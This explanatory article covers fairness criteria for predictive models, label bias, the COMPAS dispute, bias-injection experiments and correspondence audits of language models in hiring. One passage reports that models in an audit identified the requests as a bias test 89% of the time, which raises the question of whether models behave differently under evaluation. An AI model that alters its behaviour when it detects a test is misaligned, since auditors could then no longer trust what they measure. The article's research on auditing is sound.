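Here a is the applicant's actual group, a′ is another group, x is everything else on file, and u is the set of background factors that group membership does not affect. The subscript shows which group the person belongs to in the comparison. The prediction for a woman must have the same distribution as the prediction she would have received if she had been a man.

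The auditor cannot find that second prediction just by changing the entry for sex on her form. If she went to a women's college, the man she is compared with did not, and his career may also have differed. The auditor therefore needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about which features sex affects and how. No amount of data on outcomes can replace these assumptions. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, and perhaps different answers to whether the model is fair, can produce the same statistics on groups, predictions and outcomes.

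### Why the group criteria conflict

The lender in the example satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. Better programming cannot make it satisfy all three criteria, because the three results depend on one another.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is creditworthy. Let FPR be the false positive rate, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects. In a group of N people, the lender approves (1 − FNR)pN creditworthy applicants and FPR(1 − p)N others. The ratio of the second number to the first is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

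FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group B. The first factor differs because the base rates differ. For the error rates to match, the second factor must offset that difference, so the PPVs cannot match.

To reach a PPV of 80% in both groups while still approving 80% of creditworthy applicants, the lender must cut its false positive rate in B from 20% to 8.6%, approving only 60 uncreditworthy applicants instead of 140. That requires a model better at identifying uncreditworthy applicants in B than in A. If the lender still approved all 140, it would need to approve 560 creditworthy applicants from B to reach a PPV of 80%, but B has only 300.

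Demographic parity is also hard to combine with the other criteria. To approve 500 people from B, the lender must accept at least 200 who are not creditworthy. If its model does not rank the 620 rejected applicants and the lender picks the extra 120 from them at random, about 12 of those 120 will repay, and the PPV for B falls to about 50%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about three conditions on scores. The first is a strict form of calibration, in which 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same condition for people who would not repay. No scoring method can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or both groups repay at the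 same rate.

A short calculation shows why. Call the average score s₁ among people who would repay and s₀ among those who would not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀

If s₁ is less than 1, this rearranges to p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁). The second and third conditions make the right-hand side the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If s₁ is 1, then s₀ must be 0, and the model predicts perfectly.

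When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, though that doesn't help a lender choose borrowers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must either predict nearly perfectly or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers human judgement as well as algorithms, because the proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

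Mathematics therefore cannot determine which criterion to use. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that the criteria rest on unstated and often contradictory assumptions about fairness in society. One such assumption is that the records are accurate.

### What an audit misses when the labels are wrong

Suppose 100 of the people in group B recorded as bad risks were in fact creditworthy. The model treats them like everyone else with that label and approves 20 of them. Group B then has 400 creditworthy applicants, and the lender approved 240 + 20 = 260 of them, or 65%. An auditor working from the records would still report 80%.

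| | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Other applicants approved | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approved applicants who are creditworthy | 80% | 63% | 68% |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds appear to hold, even though a creditworthy person in B has a chance of approval 15 percentage points lower than one in A. Predictive parity fails in either case, but the records exaggerate the gap, so a lender who saw that only 63% of its borrowers from B were good risks might decide it had been too generous to them. Calibration has the same weakness, because it also compares scores with recorded outcomes.

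Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule do not use the label, so the wrong entries do not affect them, and the ratio is still 0.76. In this case, the low ratio reflects a real problem. If the model had approved the 100 mislabelled people at the same rate as other creditworthy applicants, it would have approved 440 people from B, and the ratio would have been 0.88. But the ratio was also 0.76 in the original example, where every label was correct. An auditor can therefore tell from the ratio that the groups are approved at different rates, but not why.

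Whether an individual fairness test detects discrimination caused by wrong labels depends on where its distance measure comes from. If a regulator sets the measure independently of the lender's records, a creditworthy applicant with a wrong label still counts as similar to other creditworthy applicants, and the test detects the different treatment. If the lender derives the measure from its own past ratings, the measure includes the same error. Counterfactual fairness compares predictions with one another, so wrong labels don't affect the comparison directly, but they can still affect it if someone fits the causal model to the same records.

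The problem is most severe when the label is a past decision. The recruiters described earlier favoured men over equally qualified women. A model that copied all their decisions would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes. It would satisfy equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity while selecting women at half the rate of men. A perfect predictor always satisfies these criteria, which Hardt and colleagues count as an advantage, but it is an advantage only if the label records what the employer cares about.

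Accurate labels can hide historical bias in the same way. If a company defines good employees as punctual ones, a model that predicts lateness perfectly will satisfy equalized odds, no matter how unequal the employees' journeys to work are.

### COMPAS

The conflict became public in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, compared them with the defendants' records over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, and a group of academics led by Anthony Flores rejected this conclusion.

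Here a "positive" is a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant. ProPublica treated every score above 4 as high-risk and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were roughly half as likely as white ones to have been scored low-risk. Chouldechova's regression on ProPublica's data gives false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones.

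Northpointe answered that the right test was predictive parity. Of the white defendants with a high-risk score, 59% reoffended, and the figure for black defendants was similar. Flores and colleagues found that calibration held as well. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, ProPublica had shown that COMPAS broke their theorem's two conditions on average scores, and ProPublica's critics had shown that it met the theorem's calibration condition.

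Both sides' figures could be right because the base rates differed. In Chouldechova's sample, 51% of the 3,696 black defendants and 39% of the 2,454 white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the PPV at 59%, would require the tool to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

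Chouldechova's result explains the unequal error rates but does not make them harmless. If a high-risk score added a year to a sentence, then on the figures above, among defendants who would never have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity and use a different cut-off for each group. In hiring or lending, this could itself count as disparate treatment.

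Some critics said ProPublica's cut-off was too low and should have been 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at that cut-off too. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

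COMPAS is not calibrated by sex, though it may be by race. In a longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) report that women with a score of 7 reoffended about 55% of the time, and men with the same score about 65%. Women with a 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a 5. Because the score ignores sex, judges who rely on it hold women to a stricter standard.

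Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalyzed ProPublica's data using methods meant to isolate the effect of race. One method gives more weight to people whose age and criminal history are rare in their racial group, so that the groups become alike in both. Another matches each black defendant with similar defendants of other races and discards those without a match. A third uses a machine-learning model to sort defendants into groups with similar characteristics, then compares scores by race within each group. Depending on the method, they estimate that black defendants received scores 12 to 19% higher than comparable defendants of other races, and Hispanic defendants received scores 5 to 9% higher.

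Unlike a comparison of error rates, these estimates account for differences in the groups' histories, but only those recorded in the data. If COMPAS used other information that differs by race, some of the gap may come from that information.

Neither side in 2016 could observe reoffending, only arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI clearance rates of 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If police catch black offenders more often than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%, and the error rates, predictive values and calibration that both sides reported are wrong by unknown amounts. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that model developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by this problem than arrests for minor offences.

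### Whether the criteria protect the people they are meant to protect

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that imposing these criteria on a model can harm the groups they were designed to help. Their main example is diabetes screening, where nobody gains from a wrong decision. Using survey data on about 15,000 US adults, they estimate that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors followed a recommendation to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. They would also screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it, which violates equalized odds.

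Doctors could achieve demographic parity by raising the screening threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients, so that they screened 75% of each group. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a test they need and some white Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one.

What happens to people near the threshold shows whether doctors apply the same standard to everyone, but error rates average over all the people above or below the threshold. If more people in one group are far above it, the averages differ even when the standard is the same. Economists call this problem inframarginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the policy that is best for patients violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

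Removing race from the model does not help either. Asian patients have more diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. Doctors who applied a 1.5% threshold to its scores would in effect be applying an actual risk threshold of 3% to Asian patients and 1% to white patients.

They criticize counterfactual fairness more strongly. They simulated a million applicants to a college with room for a quarter of them, where one racial group had had fewer educational opportunities. The only policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance, although other policies would have produced a class that was both more diverse and better prepared. Under the criterion, the best chance of admission that any applicant has must equal the average chance of all the versions of that applicant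 who might have existed in the other group. That average can equal the maximum only if every version has the maximum chance. If those versions cover every possible test score, everyone in the other group must have that chance, and the same argument then extends to the first group. A lottery is not the only option if race changes everyone's test score by the same fixed amount, because the college could then satisfy the criterion by using different cut-offs for the two groups.

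One reply to this critique is that the diabetes example assumes the risk estimates are right. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that when the label is biased, a fall in measured accuracy need not be a real loss. In the lending example, if the lender approved 60 more of the 100 mislabelled people in B, its recorded false positive rate there would rise from 20% to 29%, and the share of approved applicants marked as creditworthy would fall from 63% to 55%. The lender would appear to have sacrificed accuracy for fairness, but the share of approved applicants who were actually creditworthy would have risen from 68% to 73%.

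In criminal justice, however, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist. They show that a fairness constraint might not reduce real accuracy, but they cannot measure whether it does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also accept that labels may be biased, but they disagree with their critics about the remedy. Corbett-Davies and Goel would look for a better label and do not expect a formal criterion to correct for a bad one.

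Another reply is that equalized odds gives lenders a reason to predict better. When a lender uses a single cut-off and predicts poorly for a group, creditworthy people in that group are denied loans, and the lender loses some good customers. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction from these applicants to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better information. If the redlining bank only has to pass a calibration test, it has no such reason to look at incomes.

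A fairer model doesn't always have to be less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who report that a given problem almost always has several equally accurate models. If these differ in how they treat groups, an employer or lender can choose the one with the smallest disparity without losing accuracy.

The diabetes example is unusual because patients and doctors want the same thing. A bank and a borrower it rejects may want different things, though a borrower who defaults is also harmed. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that a lender might reasonably set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth over time. When decision-makers value diversity as well as performance, the 2023 version's proof that there is always a policy better on both counts applies to counterfactual fairness and several other causal criteria, but not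 to demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

The critique therefore applies more strongly to using a criterion as a rule that every model must satisfy than to using one to find cases that deserve a closer look. In the lending example, a ratio of 0.76 would be a good reason to check how the lender arrived at its labels, but not to approve 120 more people from B at random.

### Which criteria published evaluations use

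Putman, Lewis and Rudoler's *How is fairness measured in practice?* reviewed 312 peer-reviewed articles that tested the fairness of predictive algorithms on real data, drawn from searches covering January 2015 to March 2025. The articles used 144 mathematically distinct measures, with a median of three per article. Measures based on the confusion matrix made up 787 of the 989 uses, or about 80%. The most common measures included equalized odds, which depends on recorded outcomes, and demographic parity, which depends only on the model's predictions.

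Three quarters of the articles justified their choice of fairness measure only by citing earlier work that had used it, and under 5% gave evidence that it was valid for their case. This is a weakness when the labels may be biased, because an equalized-odds test that works well for loan repayments can be worthless for past hiring decisions. About 88% of the articles compared one algorithm with another, and under 3% compared an algorithm with human decision-makers, so most of this research cannot show whether a model is fairer than the people it might replace.

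Putman and colleagues also checked whether the articles had consulted the people affected. Two had involved people who use the algorithm in their work, and none had involved the people it makes predictions about. The review covers academic publications, so it does not show which criteria companies apply in their internal audits, or how well recruiters and loan officers understand the results they receive. Because so many measures are available, a developer can also calculate a dozen and publish only the flattering ones, which critics call "fairness washing".

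## Experiments that train models on records with a known bias

People rarely know which labels in real records are wrong, so they can't measure exactly how much past bias a model has learned. Some researchers therefore add the bias themselves. They take a set of records, treat its labels as correct and change the labels of one or both groups by a known amount. They then train a model on the altered labels and compare its choices with the original labels, which an employer or lender would not have.

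### A male advantage added to real admissions scores

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, short essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and most scores lay between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made biased copies by raising the men's scores by an average of b points and lowering the women's by the same average amount, with values of b from 0 to 2.5. This shifts the gap between men and women by 2b, or 5 points when b is 2.5.

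The researchers used an OpenAI program to convert the documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, in which similar texts get similar numbers. This gave about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They left out gender and other demographic entries. They then fitted a form of linear regression to nine tenths of the applications and used it to predict the scores of the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth until every applicant had a prediction. The top 20% by predicted score formed the admitted class.

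As b rose, the share of women in the class fell steeply, reaching effectively zero at b = 2.5. The class's average original score also fell, because lower-scoring men replaced higher-scoring women.

### How the bias gets through

The model had no column for gender, so it must have inferred gender from the text. Isley and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment on their own model. They used a language model to prepare a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and single-sex organisations such as sororities. They measured their model's bias as the average difference between its scores for the two versions.

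A short derivation shows how large this difference should be. Suppose that an applicant's text implies a probability π that the applicant is a man. Among applicants with such texts, the added bias averages bπ − b(1 − π), which is b(2π − 1). A model that predicts the biased scores as well as possible will include this amount in its prediction. If b is 2, an applicant whose text looks 95% likely to be a man's gains 1.8 points, and one whose text looks 5% likely to be a man's loses 1.8. If the text gives no clue, the applicant gains and loses nothing. The difference between the two versions is therefore

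bias = bias₀ + 2b × (πₘ − π_f)

Here πₘ and π_f are the average values of π for the male and female versions, and bias₀ is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. The inherited part is the gap added to the labels, multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal gender.

In these applications, πₘ − π_f was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the edits completely changed the model's prediction of gender. With b at 2.5, the formula gives a bias of about 3.9 points in favour of men. The measured bias broadly followed the formula over the whole range. With another embedding program, πₘ − π_f was 0.67, and the bias grew more slowly with b, as the formula predicts.

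The starting value, bias₀, was −0.64, so a model trained on the original scores slightly favoured women, though this estimate is uncertain. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something that the officers valued and that was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. They add that the same mechanism, and not only biased hiring records, could explain why Amazon's recruiting tool penalised the word "women's".

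### Four remedies compared

One obvious remedy is to redact the applications, replacing names with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". To test how well this hides gender, Isley and colleagues trained a second model to predict it. Its AUC was 99.6% on the original applications and 81.3% on the redacted ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is enough for a model to still inherit bias. If a woman's redacted application still looks 70% likely to be from a woman, a model trained with b at 2 will take 0.8 points off her score. A correspondence experiment would not detect the loss, because the male and female versions of her application become identical once redacted and so get the same score. An employer could therefore pass such a test with a model that still lowers women's scores.

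*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found similar traces in German résumés written by language models. After anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, the AUC for predicting gender was 0.900 for ChatGPT's résumés, 0.915 for Gemini's and 0.754 for those from a smaller model, Qwen 8B. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. These traces come from how language models write résumés for men and women, so they may differ from the traces in résumés that applicants write themselves.

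Orthogonalization, a statistical alternative, adjusts the embeddings until none of their numbers correlates with gender. If it removed gender completely, it would impose demographic parity, which penalises whichever group is better qualified. In the experiment, some bias remained, and the class was weaker than under the best remedy. Isley and colleagues also warn that US courts might treat the method as illegal gender balancing.

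Averaging, or marginalization, gives each applicant the mean of the scores for the male and female versions of the application. It generally did better than redaction and orthogonalization, but it also removed the small advantage that women had in the model trained on the original scores. That advantage appears to have made up for qualities the embeddings did not capture, so removing it left women underrated.

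The best remedy was to choose the inputs by hand. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions officers to turn the officers' scoring guide into a rubric of 396 criteria, which they revised whenever the model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgement. The rubric takes 335 criteria (such as grades in microeconomics) from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model rated every application on these criteria, and the researchers trained the scoring model on the ratings instead of the embeddings. The AUC for predicting gender fell to 61.7%.

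| Inputs to the model | Bias in the correspondence experiment | Women in the admitted class | Quality of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, no remedy | Rises with b, to about 3.9 points | Share falls to about zero | Falls as b rises |
| Embeddings of redacted applications | None, by design | Fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Embeddings with gender removed statistically | Moderate | Share pushed towards women's share of applicants | Lower than with the rubric |
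| Embeddings, averaged over male and female versions | None, by design | Substantially fewer than with the rubric | Much lower than with the rubric |
| Ratings on 396 criteria | Close to zero | Most even balance of men and women | Highest |

The rubric's advantage held for every value of b. A model given both the ratings and the embeddings inherited the bias again, so the advantage did not come from having more information. That model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did but the original scores less accurately, so a data scientist who had only the biased scores would have chosen the wrong model.

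In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) recommend excluding a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is positively correlated with the recorded label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a substitute for crime. A person's neighbourhood affects the chance of arrest, because police patrol some areas more than others, but it may be only weakly related to whether the person commits crimes. Including it can improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of crime. Applying the rule exactly requires knowing the true outcome, so in practice someone must judge which features are legitimate, as the admissions officers did.

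### How far the admissions result extends

The experiment covers one programme, and its design favours the rubric. The officers scored applications with a guide. The researchers built the rubric from the same guide and treated the officers' scores as the correct answers. If the officers overlooked something important, the rubric probably omits it too, and the experiment would not count this as an error.

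Isley and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with first-year grades in core quantitative courses, which admissions officers do not set. They raised the men's grades and lowered the women's, by up to one grade point on average. The rubric model again chose students with higher real grades than the embedding model did, and the mix of men and women changed much less. But only enrolled students have these grades, so the check leaves out most of the applicants an admissions model must evaluate.

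The pattern also held when they gave the advantage to white applicants instead of men, using only applicants from the United States. The embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%.

Building a rubric takes a lot of expert time, but a rubric with only a random tenth of the features still kept the bias close to zero. However, the class was weaker than with all the features.

### The same pattern in other records

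If the pattern in the formula holds generally, biased labels should do the most harm where the other features reveal which group a person belongs to. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered labels. In a dataset for predicting income, where the features reveal gender with an AUC of 0.93, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 8 percentage points with the original labels. It grew to 21 points when a fifth of women's positive labels were changed, and to 55 when all of them were. In a dataset for predicting employment, where the features reveal race with an AUC of only 0.68, changing all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels widened the gap from 5 points to 9.

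Wrong labels still lead to worse decisions when the proxies are weak, because a model that can't tell the groups apart spreads the error over everyone. This narrows the gap between groups. In the employment data, the true positive rate of white people fell as well.

Ceccon and colleagues also tried leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. When a fifth of that group's positive labels were wrong, the gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

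Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulated the whole recruitment process, so they knew who the best candidate was. In each of 5,000 training rounds, five candidates competed for one job. A fair recruiter chose the one with the highest average on five measures of merit. A biased recruiter first excluded candidates whose protected characteristics fell below a threshold, which removed between 3% and 97% of them, and ranked the rest on merit. In a separate scenario, the recruiter was fair but some candidates underperformed in tests because of a stereotype about their group.

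Wang and colleagues trained five common algorithms on records of who got the job, then measured how often each one picked the best candidate in new rounds. In the worst cases, this rate fell from about 97% with fair records to about 55% with biased ones, compared with 20% for choosing at random. More complex algorithms did no better than logistic regression, a simple standard method, although the researchers did not fully tune them. Only one algorithm, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past candidates, sometimes did slightly better with mildly biased records than with fair ones, but it was the weakest of the five when the records were fair.

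They also deleted the protected characteristics while keeping other features that correlated with them. When the correlation was 0.2, deletion improved the choices by about 25% on average at the highest level of bias. When it was 0.8, deletion made almost no difference. Deletion helped less at the higher correlation because the fitted logistic regression models gave the correlated features little weight when the protected characteristics were included, but relied on them once the protected characteristics were deleted.

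Wang and colleagues take this as support for anonymous applications, since a correlation of 0.2 is common in organisational research and 0.8 is very rare. But they gave each candidate only five correlated features, while a real application contains hundreds or thousands of words. The AUC of 81.3% for redacted admissions files suggests that real documents may be closer to the unfavourable case.

### Historical bias and label bias in simulated lending

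The experiments so far assume that any added gap between groups is an error, but in lending a recorded gap may be real. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a simulation, written with researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, that compares the two possibilities. It generates 100,000 loan applicants, half of them women, and assigns each a salary and city zone independently of sex.

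In one version, women repay less often because of wider inequalities, such as differences in income. The records are accurate, and this is historical bias. In the other, women are as creditworthy as men, but bank clerks are more lenient with men about deadlines, so the records show more men repaying on time. Baumann calls this measurement bias on the label, which is another name for label bias.

The right remedy depends on which kind of bias the records contain. Under historical bias, the lender could equalise true positive rates without losing accuracy, though gaps on other criteria grew. Imposing demographic parity made the model less accurate. Under label bias, the model became less accurate about women's real creditworthiness as the bias grew, but the lender could not have seen this from its records. Equalising true positive rates on the wrong labels did not help, but either imposing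 demographic parity or deleting sex from the data removed the unfairness.

Both successes depended on the simulation's assumptions. Demographic parity worked because the clerks were equally strict with all women. Baumann also simulated clerks who were stricter with low-paid women and more lenient with high-paid women. Demographic parity could still equalize approval rates there, but the other gaps hardly changed. Deleting sex from the data worked because neither salary nor city zone revealed an applicant's sex, which is unlikely in real loan files.

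Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness. In a companion simulation of college admissions, test scores understated the ability of one group, while the labels were correct. A model given each applicant's group could correct for this and treated the groups almost equally. Without that information, the model could not adjust the low scores, which put the group at a disadvantage.

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) generate data in much the same way. *ProbLog4Fairness* points out that historical bias and measurement bias on the label are mathematically equivalent, and differ only in what the researcher counts as the truth. A lender with only the records therefore can't tell which kind of bias they contain, and needs outside evidence, such as whether its clerks gave men more time to pay.

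### How added bias differs from real bias

Researchers choose how large a bias to add. In the admissions experiment, the largest added gap was 5 points on a scale where most applicants scored within a 7-point range. Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's original scores after adjusting for the rubric. Their best estimate was 0.17 points in men's favour, with a plausible range from 0.07 in women's favour to 0.41 in men's. The fall to almost no women therefore shows what a model would do with extremely biased records, and is not evidence of how biased this or any other programme has been.

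Most of these experiments also supply a label for every applicant. Without selective labels, they cannot test bias reversal.

Finally, the bias that researchers add is usually simpler than real prejudice. In the main admissions experiment, it depended only on gender, while a real assessor might undervalue particular subjects, careers or kinds of experience that are more common among women. Isley and colleagues tested one such case by raising the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric model still showed almost no bias between male and female versions of an application, and it admitted more women than the embedding model. But as the scoring advantage grew, the quality of the class it admitted fell, eventually below that of the embedding model's class. Field of study is one of the 396 criteria,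 so the rubric model could directly learn to overweight it.

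## Experiments that give language models matched job and loan applications

Isley and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment on their admissions models by swapping signs of gender. The method comes from research on employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run the same experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

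A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and other text, rather than learning from one firm's decisions. Webster (2025) points out in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that this text contains society's stereotypes, so a name alone can bring up associations with race, sex and class. Developers then train the model further to behave as they intend, which may weaken, hide or reverse what it learned from the text.

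### How the test works on a language model

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A language model can judge both, because researchers can start each request afresh, with no memory of the last. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made 24,024 pairs of applications for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The gap between the groups is

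gap = (b − c) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the white applicant got a "yes", and c is the number in which only the Black applicant did. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In the other 22,628 pairs, both applicants got the same answer. To check that such a gap is not chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which calculates (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and here it is 186.

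The applications differed only in the names, so the names caused the gap. The experiment cannot show where the model's association with those names came from. It might come from past discrimination recorded in the training text, from the developer's later training, or from what a name suggests about class or nationality. Isley and colleagues could trace their models' bias to the admissions scores because they had altered the scores themselves, but outside researchers can't retrain a commercial language model on different text.

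These experiments also do not show how a product on the market behaves, because a vendor may add its own instructions and software, and a recruiter may review the results. That review may not correct the model's bias, however. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 participants mirrored the biases of a simulated AI adviser.

### Conflicting results from early models

Studies of models released before 2025 are now dated, and their results showed little agreement. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random and added a name that suggested sex and race. Compared with white men with similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black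 men 0.30 lower. A comparison by race alone would have missed most of these differences, because Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points below white applicants.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so even these small differences in the average on a 100-point scale can mean that a few applicants' scores changed by five points. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. Compared with white men, the chance would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. The published version, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), covers several models, including GPT-4o. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by the researchers, reports that leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

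The University of Washington reports in *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time when ranking résumés. In *JobFair* (2024), by contrast, Wang and Wu found significant bias against men in at least one industry in seven of ten models, with the worst bias in health care. Gaebler and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment on applications for teaching jobs the same year. Webster describes the disparities they found as moderate but robust, and other reviewers count the study among those showing an advantage for women and minorities.

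*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two studies that reached different conclusions even though both tested the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening. The other found no gender or racial bias but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

### Newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5 was the only one that favoured white names and the only one that favoured men, the latter by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini,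 from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that developers' later training first overcorrected for bias in the original text and then moved closer to neutral, but their experiment doesn't test this. The models differ in size, training text and much else, and only one dates from 2023. Results differed even between two models from the same Meta family, released four months apart. The smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger had no clear gap. It is also unclear which way the bias ran at the start, since GPT-3.5 favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no but favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score.

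In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and 40 names signalling sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between groups. In shortlisting, where 56% of applicants succeeded, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

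A null result could mean that the models recognised they were being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one profile under names from different groups, and the models always ranked the copies equal. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a bias test 89% of the time. But they also always ranked the copies equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models handle race differently from other details.

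The researchers therefore also disguised the test by having the models rank candidates of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level. Only 2% of the models' unprompted answers mentioned a bias test. The researchers still found no racial gap, and with 12,000 more candidate placings they could rule out a hiring penalty larger than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place. This is strong evidence about names, but it rests on few profiles and short prompts, mostly with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off.

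### How the task and its context change the result

A model may favour different groups in different tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five older models estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were much less consistent. So while most of the models in Gao and colleagues' study were more willing to interview women, an employer that used a language model to set pay might still disadvantage them.

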